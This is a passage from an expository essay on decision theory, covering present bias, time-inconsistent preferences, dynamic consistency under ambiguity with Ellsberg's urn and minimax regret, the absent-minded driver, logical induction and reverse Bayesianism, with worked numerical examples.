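| Present-biased, commits in week 1 | 5 | 13 | No |
| Present-biased, commits before week 1 | 3 | 13 | No |
| Halves the weight with each week | 13 | 3 | No |
| Stepwise maximiser | 13 | 3 | No |

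So consistency is not enough for a good total. It isn't necessary either, since a present-biased agent that commits early enough gets the best result in both examples. (The totals in the table count every week equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin justify this as what the person would want in an imaginary week before the first, with nothing yet to decide.)

Short-sightedness and inconsistency also need different remedies. The present-biased agent saves 8 on the report if it foresees its own later choices. Foresight doesn't help a stepwise maximiser, which would ignore those choices even if it predicted them perfectly. It also wouldn't give up any immediate reward to commit itself, because the benefit would come later. But if someone else set a deadline in week 1, the stepwise maximiser would save 10.

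One kind of loss does point to inconsistency. Compared with never joining, the gym member who goes home is worse off at one step and better off at none. An exponential discounter that gives every step some weight never does this, however impatient it is. A present-biased person can do it even when they foresee their own later choices, as another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples shows. Suppose a person must do an activity once in one of three weeks, and its reward is immediate but its cost is delayed. The reward is 0 and the cost 1 in week 1, 5 and 8 in week 2, and 1 and 0 in week 3, so week 3 is plainly better than week 1. If a present-biased person who gives later rewards and costs half weight reached week 2, they would act then, because acting would be worth 5 − 4 = 1 to them and waiting 0.5. A sophisticated person foresees this in week 1. Acting at once is worth −0.5 to them and waiting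 is worth half of 5 − 8, or −1.5, so they act in week 1 and incur a cost of 1 for no reward.

A change of plan is weaker evidence of time-inconsistent preferences, because new information or a change of mood can also cause one. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models people whose patience varies randomly over time. They behave much like present-biased people, but their preferences are time-consistent, because each person's view of what they should do at each possible level of patience stays the same from date to date.

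### Two consistent goals can make an inconsistent agent

An agent can become inconsistent even if each of its goals discounts exponentially. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the weight of play halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values together:

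| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same four values, so it plays again, and it ends up playing for ever. By its own valuation on the first day, this is the worst plan of the four. (Without discounting, playing for ever would be the best, because play brings 0.5 a day and work only 0.3.)

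Pitis proves that no choice of weights can solve this problem if the combined reward depends only on the current situation and action. The proof assumes that each goal, and the combination, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every goal is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Let the two discount factors be $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Seen from today, everything that happens from tomorrow onwards has weights $w_1\gamma_1$ and $w_2\gamma_2$. When tomorrow comes, an agent that ignores its history uses $w_1$ and $w_2$ again. If both goals matter, it ranks tomorrow's options the same way on both days, whatever those options are, only if

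$$\frac{w_1\gamma_1}{w_2\gamma_2} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

which requires $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$. A household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one would face the same difficulty.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. At each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor and uses the result as the weight for the next step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working for ever from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. A day of play now counts for less than it did at the start, so the combined reward depends on what came before. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

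This makes the agent consistent by binding it to its first day's preferences on every later day. Pitis doubts that an agent should stay bound to them for ever, especially if its preferences change, and suggests a compromise in which the weights drift back towards their original values. At every step, the new weight is $\eta$ times the consistent weight plus $1 - \eta$ times the original one, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The agent in the example still plays once and then works if $\eta$ is high enough, but it plays for ever if $\eta$ is 0.

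## Which ways of handling uncertainty make an agent abandon its own best plan?

The agents in the last section abandoned their plans because time had passed. New information can also make an agent abandon its plan, even if the agent gives every step equal weight and knew exactly what it might be told. This never happens to a planner that updates by conditioning and maximises expected reward. Its initial expected total is a weighted average of what its plan is worth in each knowledge state it might reach, so if it could do better in one of those states, it would have planned to do so from the start. Agents that handle uncertainty in other ways may abandon their plans.

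An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later point the plan reaches. It satisfies *consequentialism* (not the moral theory of the same name) if it ignores every branch that chance or its own choices have ruled out. The economist Mark Machina compared consequentialism to cutting a decision tree just before the current choice and treating what remains as the whole problem.

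### Thirty red balls

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and if it is yellow, the agent gets 100. If not, the agent learns only that it is not yellow, and then bets on red or black to win 100. Daniel Ellsberg published the original, one-stage version of this problem in 1961.

Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*. One way to deal with it is to rank plans by their lowest expected reward across all possible mixtures, from 0 to 60 black balls. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms for this rule, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989.

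If the agent plans to bet on black, it wins with a black or a yellow ball. There are 60 of those whatever the mixture, so the plan is worth 66.7. If it plans to bet on red, it can count on only the 30 red balls, so the plan is worth 33.3. It therefore plans to bet on black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions on this separately for each mixture. If there are no black balls, the ball must be red. If there are 60 black balls, the chance of red is 1/3.

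| | Worst case at the start | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 66.7 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The agent bets on red, and so carries out the plan it had ranked lower. This is the last step, so the agent isn't neglecting later ones. It abandons its better plan because betting on red scores best by what it now knows.

At the start, the black and yellow balls insured each other, because fewer of one meant more of the other. The news removes that insurance. In terms of scores, worst cases don't obey the law of iterated expectations. If $X$ is a plan's reward and $e$ is what the agent might hear, then in general

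$$\min_P \sum_e P(e)\, E_P[X \mid e] \;\ge\; \min_P \sum_e P(e)\, \min_Q E_Q[X \mid e]$$

The left-hand side uses one mixture of balls throughout. The right-hand side can use a mixture with no yellow balls to weight the messages and another with no black balls to value the bet, although the urn can't lack both colours. For the plan of betting on black, the left-hand side is 66.7 and the right-hand side is 0.

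Like the cautious agent at the two wells, this agent isn't trying to maximise an expected total, so we have to judge it by its own measure. By its initial measure, it loses 33.3 by switching bets. Someone who expected 30 black balls on average would value both bets equally, before and after the news, and would see no loss in the switch.

A small fee turns this into a loss by any measure. Suppose the agent can take a fixed bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay 1 to keep the choice between red and black open until it hears about yellow. It values the open choice at 65.7, so it pays. It then bets on red and ends up with exactly 1 less than the free bet would have given, whichever ball is drawn. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a case like this to show that an agent that doesn't foresee its own reversals can choose something worse in every outcome,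 which is the third grade of failure.

### From consistency to expected utility

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that consequentialism and dynamic consistency lead an agent towards maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. With probability $p$ it will choose between them, and otherwise it will get C.

1. By consequentialism, C is irrelevant once the choice arrives, so the agent picks A.
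2. By dynamic consistency, planning to pick A must therefore have been best at the start.
3. That plan amounts to a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The agent must prefer it to the same gamble with B in place of A.

This is the independence axiom. If an agent satisfies it and has preferences that are also complete, transitive and continuous, the agent maximises expected utility. The argument assumes that both principles hold in every possible decision tree, and that the agent judges a plan only by the probabilities of its outcomes.

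The same steps lead to Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* if an uncertain event replaces the probability $p$. According to this principle, if two plans have the same result unless some event occurs, that shared result should not affect which plan the agent prefers. The urn agent violates this principle. It plans black when yellow pays 100, but if yellow paid 0, planning red would be worth 33.3 and planning black 0, so it would plan red. Once the agent learns "not yellow", the two versions are identical. A consequentialist agent then makes the same bet in both, so it has to break one of its two plans.

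Such reversals can happen even when the agent knows the probabilities. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) describes one based on a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953, in which one of 100 numbered balls is drawn. In a version with simple payoffs, balls 12 to 100 bring a prize worth 1. If the ball is between 1 and 11, the agent can take the same prize or gamble on one worth 2, which it gets unless the ball is number 1. To score a plan, the agent squares the chance of getting at least each unit of value and adds the squares. This makes it averse to small risks of getting nothing. At first, it plans to take the sure prize, because that plan scores 1 and planning to gamble scores $0.99^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.9901$. But once it hears that the ball is between 1 and 11, it gambles, because the gamble now scores $2 \times (10/11)^2$, or about 1.65, while the sure prize still scores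 1.

In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) proved that an agent must have a single probability distribution and update it by Bayes's rule if it meets two conditions. It must satisfy all of Savage's axioms except possibly the sure-thing principle, and it must be able to update its preferences after any event in a way that respects its original plan. The urn agent can't meet both conditions. It prefers red to black when yellow pays nothing, which would require red to be more likely, but it prefers black to red when yellow pays 100, which would require black to be more likely.

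The theorem alone does not require expected utility. The agent with the numbered balls has ordinary probabilities, and it could carry out its plan by letting the prizes on balls 12 to 100 influence its later choice. That would violate consequentialism, which Hammond's argument must also assume.

For agents that do maximise expected utility, dynamic consistency guarantees very little about accuracy. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sets out the standard result that such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it can be described as a Bayesian with some view, possibly mistaken, of how its evidence arises. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, but a doctor who starts at 50% moves only to 60% after a positive result and to 40% after a negative one. The doctor under-reacts but is still consistent, because a Bayesian who thought the test was right 60% of the time would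 update in the same way.

### Regret and a shrinking menu

Another rule for ambiguous situations, *minimax regret*, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here means how far a single decision falls short of the best option for the true state of the world, not the cumulative shortfall in a bandit problem. An agent that follows this rule is trying to limit its hindsight gap, so its reversals are especially relevant to judging steps by later knowledge.

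Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give the example of a diner who is allergic either to MSG or to basil but doesn't know which. The diner first picks a restaurant and then orders. All the Italian food contains basil. At the Chinese restaurant, the stir-fry contains MSG, and the plain rice is safe but dull. The following payoffs reproduce their figures:

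| | If allergic to MSG | If allergic to basil | Worst regret at the start | Worst regret at the Chinese restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food | 5 | −3 | 6 | No longer available |
| Stir-fry | −2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Rice | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The diner sets out for the Chinese restaurant to eat rice, but orders the stir-fry on arrival. The only change is that the Italian food is no longer an option. While it was available, it was the main source of regret about not eating something tastier, especially if the diner chose the stir-fry.

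If the diner kept comparing each dish with the Italian food, rice would still have a regret of 5 and stir-fry 7, so the diner would stick to the plan. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that keeping options the agent has already given up in the comparison always prevents reversals when the agent learns nothing new. When the agent does learn something, keeping those options is still necessary to prevent reversals but no longer sufficient.

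In the urn example, no option disappears, and the agent regrets a wrong bet by 100. At the start, the worst expected regret is 33.3 for planning to bet on black, because 30 balls are red, and 66.7 for planning to bet on red, because up to 60 may be black. After the agent learns "not yellow", the worst expected regret is 100 for black and 66.7 for red, so it switches from black to red.

The agent switches from black to red because of the mixture with no black balls. That mixture gave "not yellow" a probability of only 1/3, while the mixture with 60 black balls made it certain. Updating each mixture separately ignores this difference. A rule that Halpern and Leung introduced in 2012 weights each mixture by the probability it gave to "not yellow". The weighted regret of betting on black is then 33.3 for every mixture, while that of betting on red can reach 66.7, so the agent keeps its plan.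 The weights don't help the diner, who has received no evidence.

### Keeping the plan

In 1989 Machina responded by giving up consequentialism, the assumption that an agent should ignore whatever can no longer happen. In one of his examples, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. The girl wins the toss, and the boy asks for another. Under consequentialism, the mother faces the same choice as before and should toss again. She refuses, because the boy has already had his chance.

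Edward McClennen defended a related idea called *resolute choice* in 1990, in which the agent treats having adopted a plan as a reason to carry it out. In the urn example, a resolute agent who hears "not yellow" still bets on black as planned and keeps the 66.7.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent lets past costs affect its choices. Suppose a yellow ball pays 0, but the agent can buy an increase to 100 in advance. The agent buys if the price is below 33.3, since 66.7 minus the price is then more than the 33.3 it can get without buying. At a price of 30 it buys, learns that the ball isn't yellow, and bets on black. At a price of 40 it doesn't buy, gets the same news, and bets on red, even though the urn and the remaining bets are the same in both cases and any money paid is already gone.

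In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to the published version of their critique, Siniscalchi argues that the price in this example only settles which plan the agent adopts, and that the later bet depends on what yellow would have paid. Giving up consequentialism means accepting that dependence, so calling it irrational assumes the principle in dispute. The reply seems right about the logic, though an observer who saw only the final bet still couldn't predict the agent's choice.

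**Restricting the set of probabilities.** Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both principles but allow only *rectangular* sets of probabilities. A set is rectangular if combining one member's chances of each message with another member's chances after that message always gives a member of the set. With rectangular sets, worst-case choice is dynamically consistent because the two sides of the inequality above are equal.

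The urn's set isn't rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 if the urn has no black balls, and the probability of red given "not yellow" is 1/3 if it has 60. Multiplying these gives red a probability of 1/9, or 10 balls out of 90, but the agent knows that 30 are red.

Adding every such combination to the set makes the agent consistent, but it also discards the agent's knowledge of how many balls are red and makes it give up the better plan. The set now includes a case in which every ball is red, so planning black has a worst case of 0. Planning red is still worth 33.3, so the agent plans red from the start and sticks to it.

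*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) represents worst-case choice after the data by a larger set of beliefs at the start, and examines whether this enlargement changes the value of actions that ignore the data. It does for the urn's rectangular set, where the value of a simple bet on red, made before the draw and paying nothing on yellow, falls from 33.3 to 11.1.

The restriction also depends on what the agent will be told. If someone announces whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is yellow, the original set is already rectangular, because every mixture gives red a probability of 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply to one announcement but not the other. Halpern and Leung note that rectangularity often fails in practice.

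**Changing the updating rule.** Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, let the agent discard some of the possible probabilities after the news, so that its original plan remains best. In the urn example, the agent can discard every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. Betting on black then has a worst case of 15/45, or 33.3, which ties with red, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. Epstein and Le Breton's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Hanany and Klibanoff use a weaker form of dynamic consistency, which requires only that the chosen plan remain best among the options the agent had. Their later paper, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extends the method to other models of ambiguity and to minimax regret.

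The drawback is that the agent has to form different beliefs from the same news in different problems. Suppose it has a third option after "not yellow", a certain payment of 60. It still initially plans to choose black if yellow pays 100 (66.7 against 60) and red if yellow pays nothing (33.3 against 20). To carry out the first plan, it must believe that there are at least 45 black balls, so that black has at least a 60% chance. To carry out the second, it must believe that there are at most 20. Hanany and Klibanoff use a similar example to show that beliefs unavoidably depend on the problem in this way.

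Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of belief, and add that the rule gives the agent no guidance beyond making a plan and keeping to it. The agent must first solve the whole problem, whereas a Bayesian only needs to work out what to do in the situation that arises. Siniscalchi doesn't accept that the rule is irrational but shares some of their unease, because ambiguity is supposed to reflect a lack of information, and here it also depends on payments the agent can no longer receive.

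*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses such a dependence to test the plan. A worst-case plan is also the best plan for an agent with a *least favourable* probability distribution, and it remains best as that distribution is updated. At the urn, one such distribution is certainty that all 60 unknown balls are black. After "not yellow" it gives black a 2/3 chance, so the agent bets on black. But if an agent would find that distribution hard to believe after seeing the data, it has reason to doubt the plan. The paper finds that minimax-regret rules for choosing medical or social treatments can fail this test in realistic settings, and it proposes a class of worst-case rules that remain credible.

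An agent can also reverse its plan if its later self ignores where its beliefs came from. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent puts the chance that a project is good between 30% and 70%. The project pays 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and a safe option pays 0.3. A test that is right 80% of the time comes out positive. Updating both ends of the range gives 63% to 90%, so the project is worth 0.26 in the worst case and the agent should choose the safe option. If the later self instead builds a fresh range of 70% to 90% around its new best estimate of 80%, the project is worth 0.4 in the worst case and the agent chooses it.

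**Predicting one's later choices.** The remaining response is to keep consequentialism and plan around the changes in preference that will come, as Strotz's sophisticated agents do. Siniscalchi gives axioms for this approach, based on an agent's preferences between whole decision trees. For example, if an agent would like to commit to black but is indifferent between leaving the choice open and committing to red, we can infer that it expects to bet on red.

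At the urn, this agent knows that it will bet on red after "not yellow", so it values its position at 33.3. Suppose it can instead decline to bet and receive 50 if the ball is not yellow and 100 if it is. The agent declines because the worst case is then 50, although it would have preferred to plan to bet on black and carry out that plan. It also refuses to pay the fee that the unsuspecting agent wasted.

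| Agent at the original urn | Plan | Bet after "not yellow" | Worst case, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee its reversal | Black | Red | 33.3 |
| Resolute | Black | Black | 66.7 |
| Uses a rectangular set | Red | Red | 33.3 |
| Changes its updating rule | Black | Black | 66.7 |
| Predicts its later bet | Red | Red | 33.3 |

(The last column uses the original set of mixtures for every agent.)

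An agent can also avoid reversals by leaving some plans unranked. Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should prefer one plan to another only if it is better under every probability distribution in the agent's set. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) calls it a kind of folk theorem that Bewley's model is dynamically consistent when each distribution is updated separately. In the urn example, black is the better bet if there are more than 30 black balls and red is better if there are fewer, both before and after the news. The agent therefore has no preference to reverse at either point, but it needs some other way to choose.

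### Paying not to know

An agent that predicts its own reversals may want to avoid information. Suppose it can bet on black before hearing anything about yellow, for a worst case of 66.7. If it waits for the news, it will bet on red, for a worst case of 33.3. It would therefore pay up to 33.3 to avoid the news. By Good's theorem, a planner that conditions on what it learns and maximises expected reward never pays to avoid information.

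Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this is a problem for anyone who considers Ellsberg's choices rational. People usually justify ambiguity aversion by saying they lack reliable information, so it is odd that the aversion leads them to refuse information.

Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in more than information. Betting early also commits the agent to black, and the agent pays for that commitment. If the agent could commit to any plan, information could never make it worse off, because it could always commit to acting the same way whatever it learned.

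In the original problem, the news would be worthless even to an agent that could commit itself, because the choice between red and black matters only if the ball isn't yellow. Siniscalchi changes the problem so that the news is useful. An agent that hears nothing must bet either on "red or yellow" or on black alone, and the better of these is worth 33.3. An agent that hears whether the ball is yellow can bet on yellow when it is, and on red or black when it isn't. If it could commit itself to betting on black when the ball isn't yellow, it would have 66.7, so the news would be worth 33.3. Without commitment it will bet on red and end up with 33.3, so the news is worth nothing to it. Siniscalchi has another example in which the news keeps part of its value.

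Al-Najjar and Weinstein disagree with Siniscalchi about whether this need for commitment is legitimate. They accept that smokers can reasonably throw away their cigarettes, because a craving is a physical fact that smokers can't reason away. But a way of handling uncertainty is a tool the agent has adopted, and the agent can replace it if it leads to paying to avoid information. Siniscalchi answers that a theorist should consider only preferences that the agent still holds after such reflection. If an agent understands that it will switch to red and still prefers red when the time comes, then criticising it for wanting commitment repeats the objection to its inconsistency.

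They also disagree about why people make Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are misapplying a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where an opponent who knows the odds may have rigged them. Siniscalchi doubts that this explains results from so many countries and age groups, and points to experiments designed to rule it out.

Siniscalchi sees the debate as a choice of which two of three properties to keep: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Hill (2020) argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict.

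An agent that wants only the highest expected total doesn't face this choice, because it doesn't need a special attitude to ambiguity. It can assign probabilities to the mixtures, and then it will still be willing to follow its plan after the news. For example, if it thinks all 61 mixtures are equally likely, it values both bets at 66.7 at the start and at 50 after "not yellow", so it has no reason to pay to avoid the news or to regret hearing it. These probabilities may be badly wrong, and an agent that would rather have a guarantee than trust them has a reason to judge bets by their worst cases. In the urn example, such an agent keeps its guarantee of 66.7 only if it can commit to a bet before hearing the news, or if it can still take into account what yellow would have paid.

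## What if the agent forgets, calculates something new, or meets an unforeseen possibility?

The agents at the urn responded differently to hearing "not yellow", but they had all known that they might hear it, and they all remembered it when they bet. Conditioning depends on both. It also assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so the agent can't learn anything just by thinking. Even an agent that maximises expected reward by one fixed standard can break these assumptions.

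### Two exits that look alike

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a forgetful driver in a bar, planning the trip home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second one the driver won't remember having passed the first. The driver can therefore choose in advance only a single probability $p$ of driving on at any exit.

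The driver gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. (A stepwise maximiser would take the first exit and get 0. At the first exit neither choice brings any immediate reward, and at the second, exiting brings 4 instead of 1.)

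Now the driver comes to an exit and reconsiders. Under the plan, every trip passes the first exit and two trips in three reach the second, so three out of every five exits the driver sees are first exits. The driver therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If the driver now picks a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p)$$

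This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who drives on with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only 1 per trip. The driver wants the same things as before and has learned nothing since leaving the bar, because reaching an exit was certain. Yet maximising expected reward at the exit seems to lead to a worse plan.

Part of the problem is that the 3/5 was calculated from the old plan. If the driver expected to drive on with probability 1/3 at every exit, the probability of being at the first would be 3/4, and the best choice would then be to drive on with probability 1/2. The only plan the driver would not revise in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19.

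Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and has to take the choice at the other exit as given. Suppose the driver expects to follow the plan at the other exit. Exiting now is then worth

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

Driving on from the first exit leads home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. Driving on now is therefore worth

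$$\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

The two are equal, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Any other plan would give the driver a reason to abandon it. If the driver expects to drive on with probability $q$ at the other exit, driving on now beats exiting by $(4-6q)/(1+q)$, which is 0 only when $q = 2/3$.

Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation, but they don't accept that it is the only correct way to reason. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of choice as a single event when identical circumstances will come up at the next exit. In *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2023), Milano and Perea let the driver assume that the same choice applies at both exits and adjust the probability of being at the first exit to match. Their driver continues with probability 0.53, a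 plan worth about 1.28. They prove that, in their model, only their way of updating protects the driver from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A commenter on a forum post about the problem rejects the formula that gives 0.53 because it double-counts trips that pass both exits, although each trip has only one payoff.

That objection seems decisive for an agent that wants the highest average reward per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein also say that sticking to the best initial plan is the right rule of behaviour, and disagree only about how to justify it at the exit.

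The best plan can pass Aumann and colleagues' test, but so can a worse one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice. It gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for left both times, and 0 otherwise. "Always left" passes the test, because changing either choice alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case with a different kind of information in which even the best plan fails the test.

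### What forgetting does to the totals

The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on reaching an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with pointing out that, in the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse it at the exit. The estimate rises because better trips reach more exits. Of every three trips, one ends at the first exit and pays 0, while the other two reach both exits and pay 2 on average. Averaging over every exit reached counts each of those two trips twice, which gives $(0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 8/5$.

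*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that such a shift need not make someone change a plan. The passenger sits in a car that turns off at each of two exits with probability 1/2, and can't tell the exits apart. At the start, the chance that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger puts it at 1/3. Someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The ticket loses $5 on average by the first estimate, but seems to gain $3.33 by the second. But a passenger who planned from the start to buy a ticket at every exit would expect a profit of $5 per trip, and would have no reason to change that plan at an exit.

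By the end of the trip, the double counting is gone. The driver arrives somewhere worth 0, 4 or 1, and these results average 4/3, which was the plan's expected total at the start.

More ordinary forgetting has a similar effect. Suppose the planner at the two wells tries B, uses the better well for the other two steps, and then forgets everything except the policy it followed. Its retrospective total is 21, the same as its initial expected total, whether B was full or dry. But after the first draw, it knew whether it would collect 30 or 12 and could predict that its final estimate would be 21.

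| | B is full | B is dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total before the first draw | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Expected total after the first draw | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Retrospective total after forgetting | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The average still holds because the law of iterated expectations requires only that the final knowledge states divide the possible runs into separate groups. For an agent's estimate at an intermediate step to match its expectation of its later estimates, the agent must also remember everything it knew at that step. The driver's knowledge at the exits doesn't meet even the first requirement, because the driver can be in the same knowledge state twice in a single run.

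If a system forgets, its final judgement, which Goertzel's claim relies on, can be less accurate than an earlier one. For example, the forgetful planner that found B dry has collected 12 but estimates its total at 21.

### Learning by calculation

The systems that Goertzel describes gain much of their knowledge by inference. To reason forwards, a system picks two statements and an inference rule, derives a conclusion, and stores it. The conclusion can change how the system would score an earlier step, even though it has observed nothing new.

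Standard probability theory can't describe this kind of learning. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything.

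I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, used the term *dynamic probability* for one that can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player might think White has an even chance of a forced win, then raise this to 90% after an hour's analysis, even though the position on the board already determined the answer.

Suppose well B gives 10 if that digit of π is odd and 0 if it is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can treat it like a coin toss and value a draw from B at 5. As long as it does this consistently, the earlier results about the three totals still hold under the agent's own probabilities, and a calculation works like an observation. A stepwise maximiser would undervalue calculation just as it undervalues observation, and would never spend a step on it.

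Consistency is hard to maintain when many statements depend on each other. Suppose an agent thinks that a large number has a 40% chance of being divisible by 3 and a 50% chance of being divisible by 9, because it hasn't noticed that any number divisible by 9 is also divisible by 3. A bookmaker who has noticed can pay the agent 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is divisible by 3, and charge the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is divisible by 9. The agent loses 10 cents if the number is divisible by both or by neither, and $1.10 if it is divisible only by 3. No set of weights over possibilities could produce both of the agent's estimates, so the law of iterated expectations doesn't apply to them. When the agent notices the connection, it has to change at least one estimate, which will also change the score of any step that relied on it.

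Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a separate process slowly produces proofs. They treat each probability as a market price. If a sentence has a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy computable in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. Traders could keep profiting from repeated mistakes like the one about divisibility, so a logical inductor must learn to avoid them. For digits of π that are too hard to predict, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

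Logical inductors also approximately satisfy the law of iterated expectations. Take a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a computer can generate efficiently. As the days pass, the gap between the probability a logical inductor gives to the day's sentence and the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day shrinks to zero. A related result, called *self-trust*, is that conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 70%, its present probability for that sentence is at least about 70%, with an error that also shrinks to zero. In the limit, then, a logical inductor can't predict that further thinking will move its estimates in a particular direction.

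Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these properties hold only in the limit, or have poor bounds on how soon they set in, so they guarantee little for an agent with only a hundred steps. On any particular day, the agent's estimate could be far from what it should expect to think later. Even errors that shrink to zero can add up without limit. For example, an error of $1/n$ on day $n$ adds up to about 7.5 over the first 1,000 days. The algorithm also doesn't choose which calculations are worth doing, so an agent that uses it still needs some other way to decide when to stop and think.

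Thinking can also produce a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and the old observations then became strong evidence for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian could never discover a new hypothesis in this way, because it would have had general relativity among its hypotheses from the start.

### Possibilities missing from the list

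In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010, final version 2013), Karni and Vierø propose a rule for agents that discover new possibilities. The agent adds the new possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. This reverses conditioning, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. They also assume that the agent's attitude to risk doesn't change.

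The doctor in the earlier example has given a patient a new drug, scored that step at 5, and hasn't seen the result. A standard drug would have been worth 4. The doctor then reads about a kind of delayed harm, worth −20, that they had never thought of, and gives it a probability of 20%.

| Effect of the new drug | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 10 | 50% | 40% |
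| It does nothing | 0 | 50% | 40% |
| It causes delayed harm | −20 | Not considered | 20% |
| Expected reward | | 5 | 0 |

The two original possibilities are still equally likely, as the rule requires, but the step now looks like a mistake. How bad it looks depends on the new possibility's probability, $s$, which the rule leaves open. The new drug's expected reward is $5 - 25s$, so it would still look better than the standard one if $s$ were below 4%. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, lists this freedom to choose $s$ as one of the rule's main features.

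The philosopher Anna Mahtani argued in 2021 that the rule can't apply to every description of the old possibilities. In one of her examples, a guest stays in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks that Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. It then occurs to the guest that the flat may have another tenant. Suppose the guest gives this person a 20% chance of being the singer, and Bob and the landlord 40% each. The odds of Bob against the landlord are still even, but the odds of "a tenant" against "the landlord" have changed from 50–50 to 60–40. The guest could keep both sets of odds fixed only by giving the other tenant no chance of being the singer.

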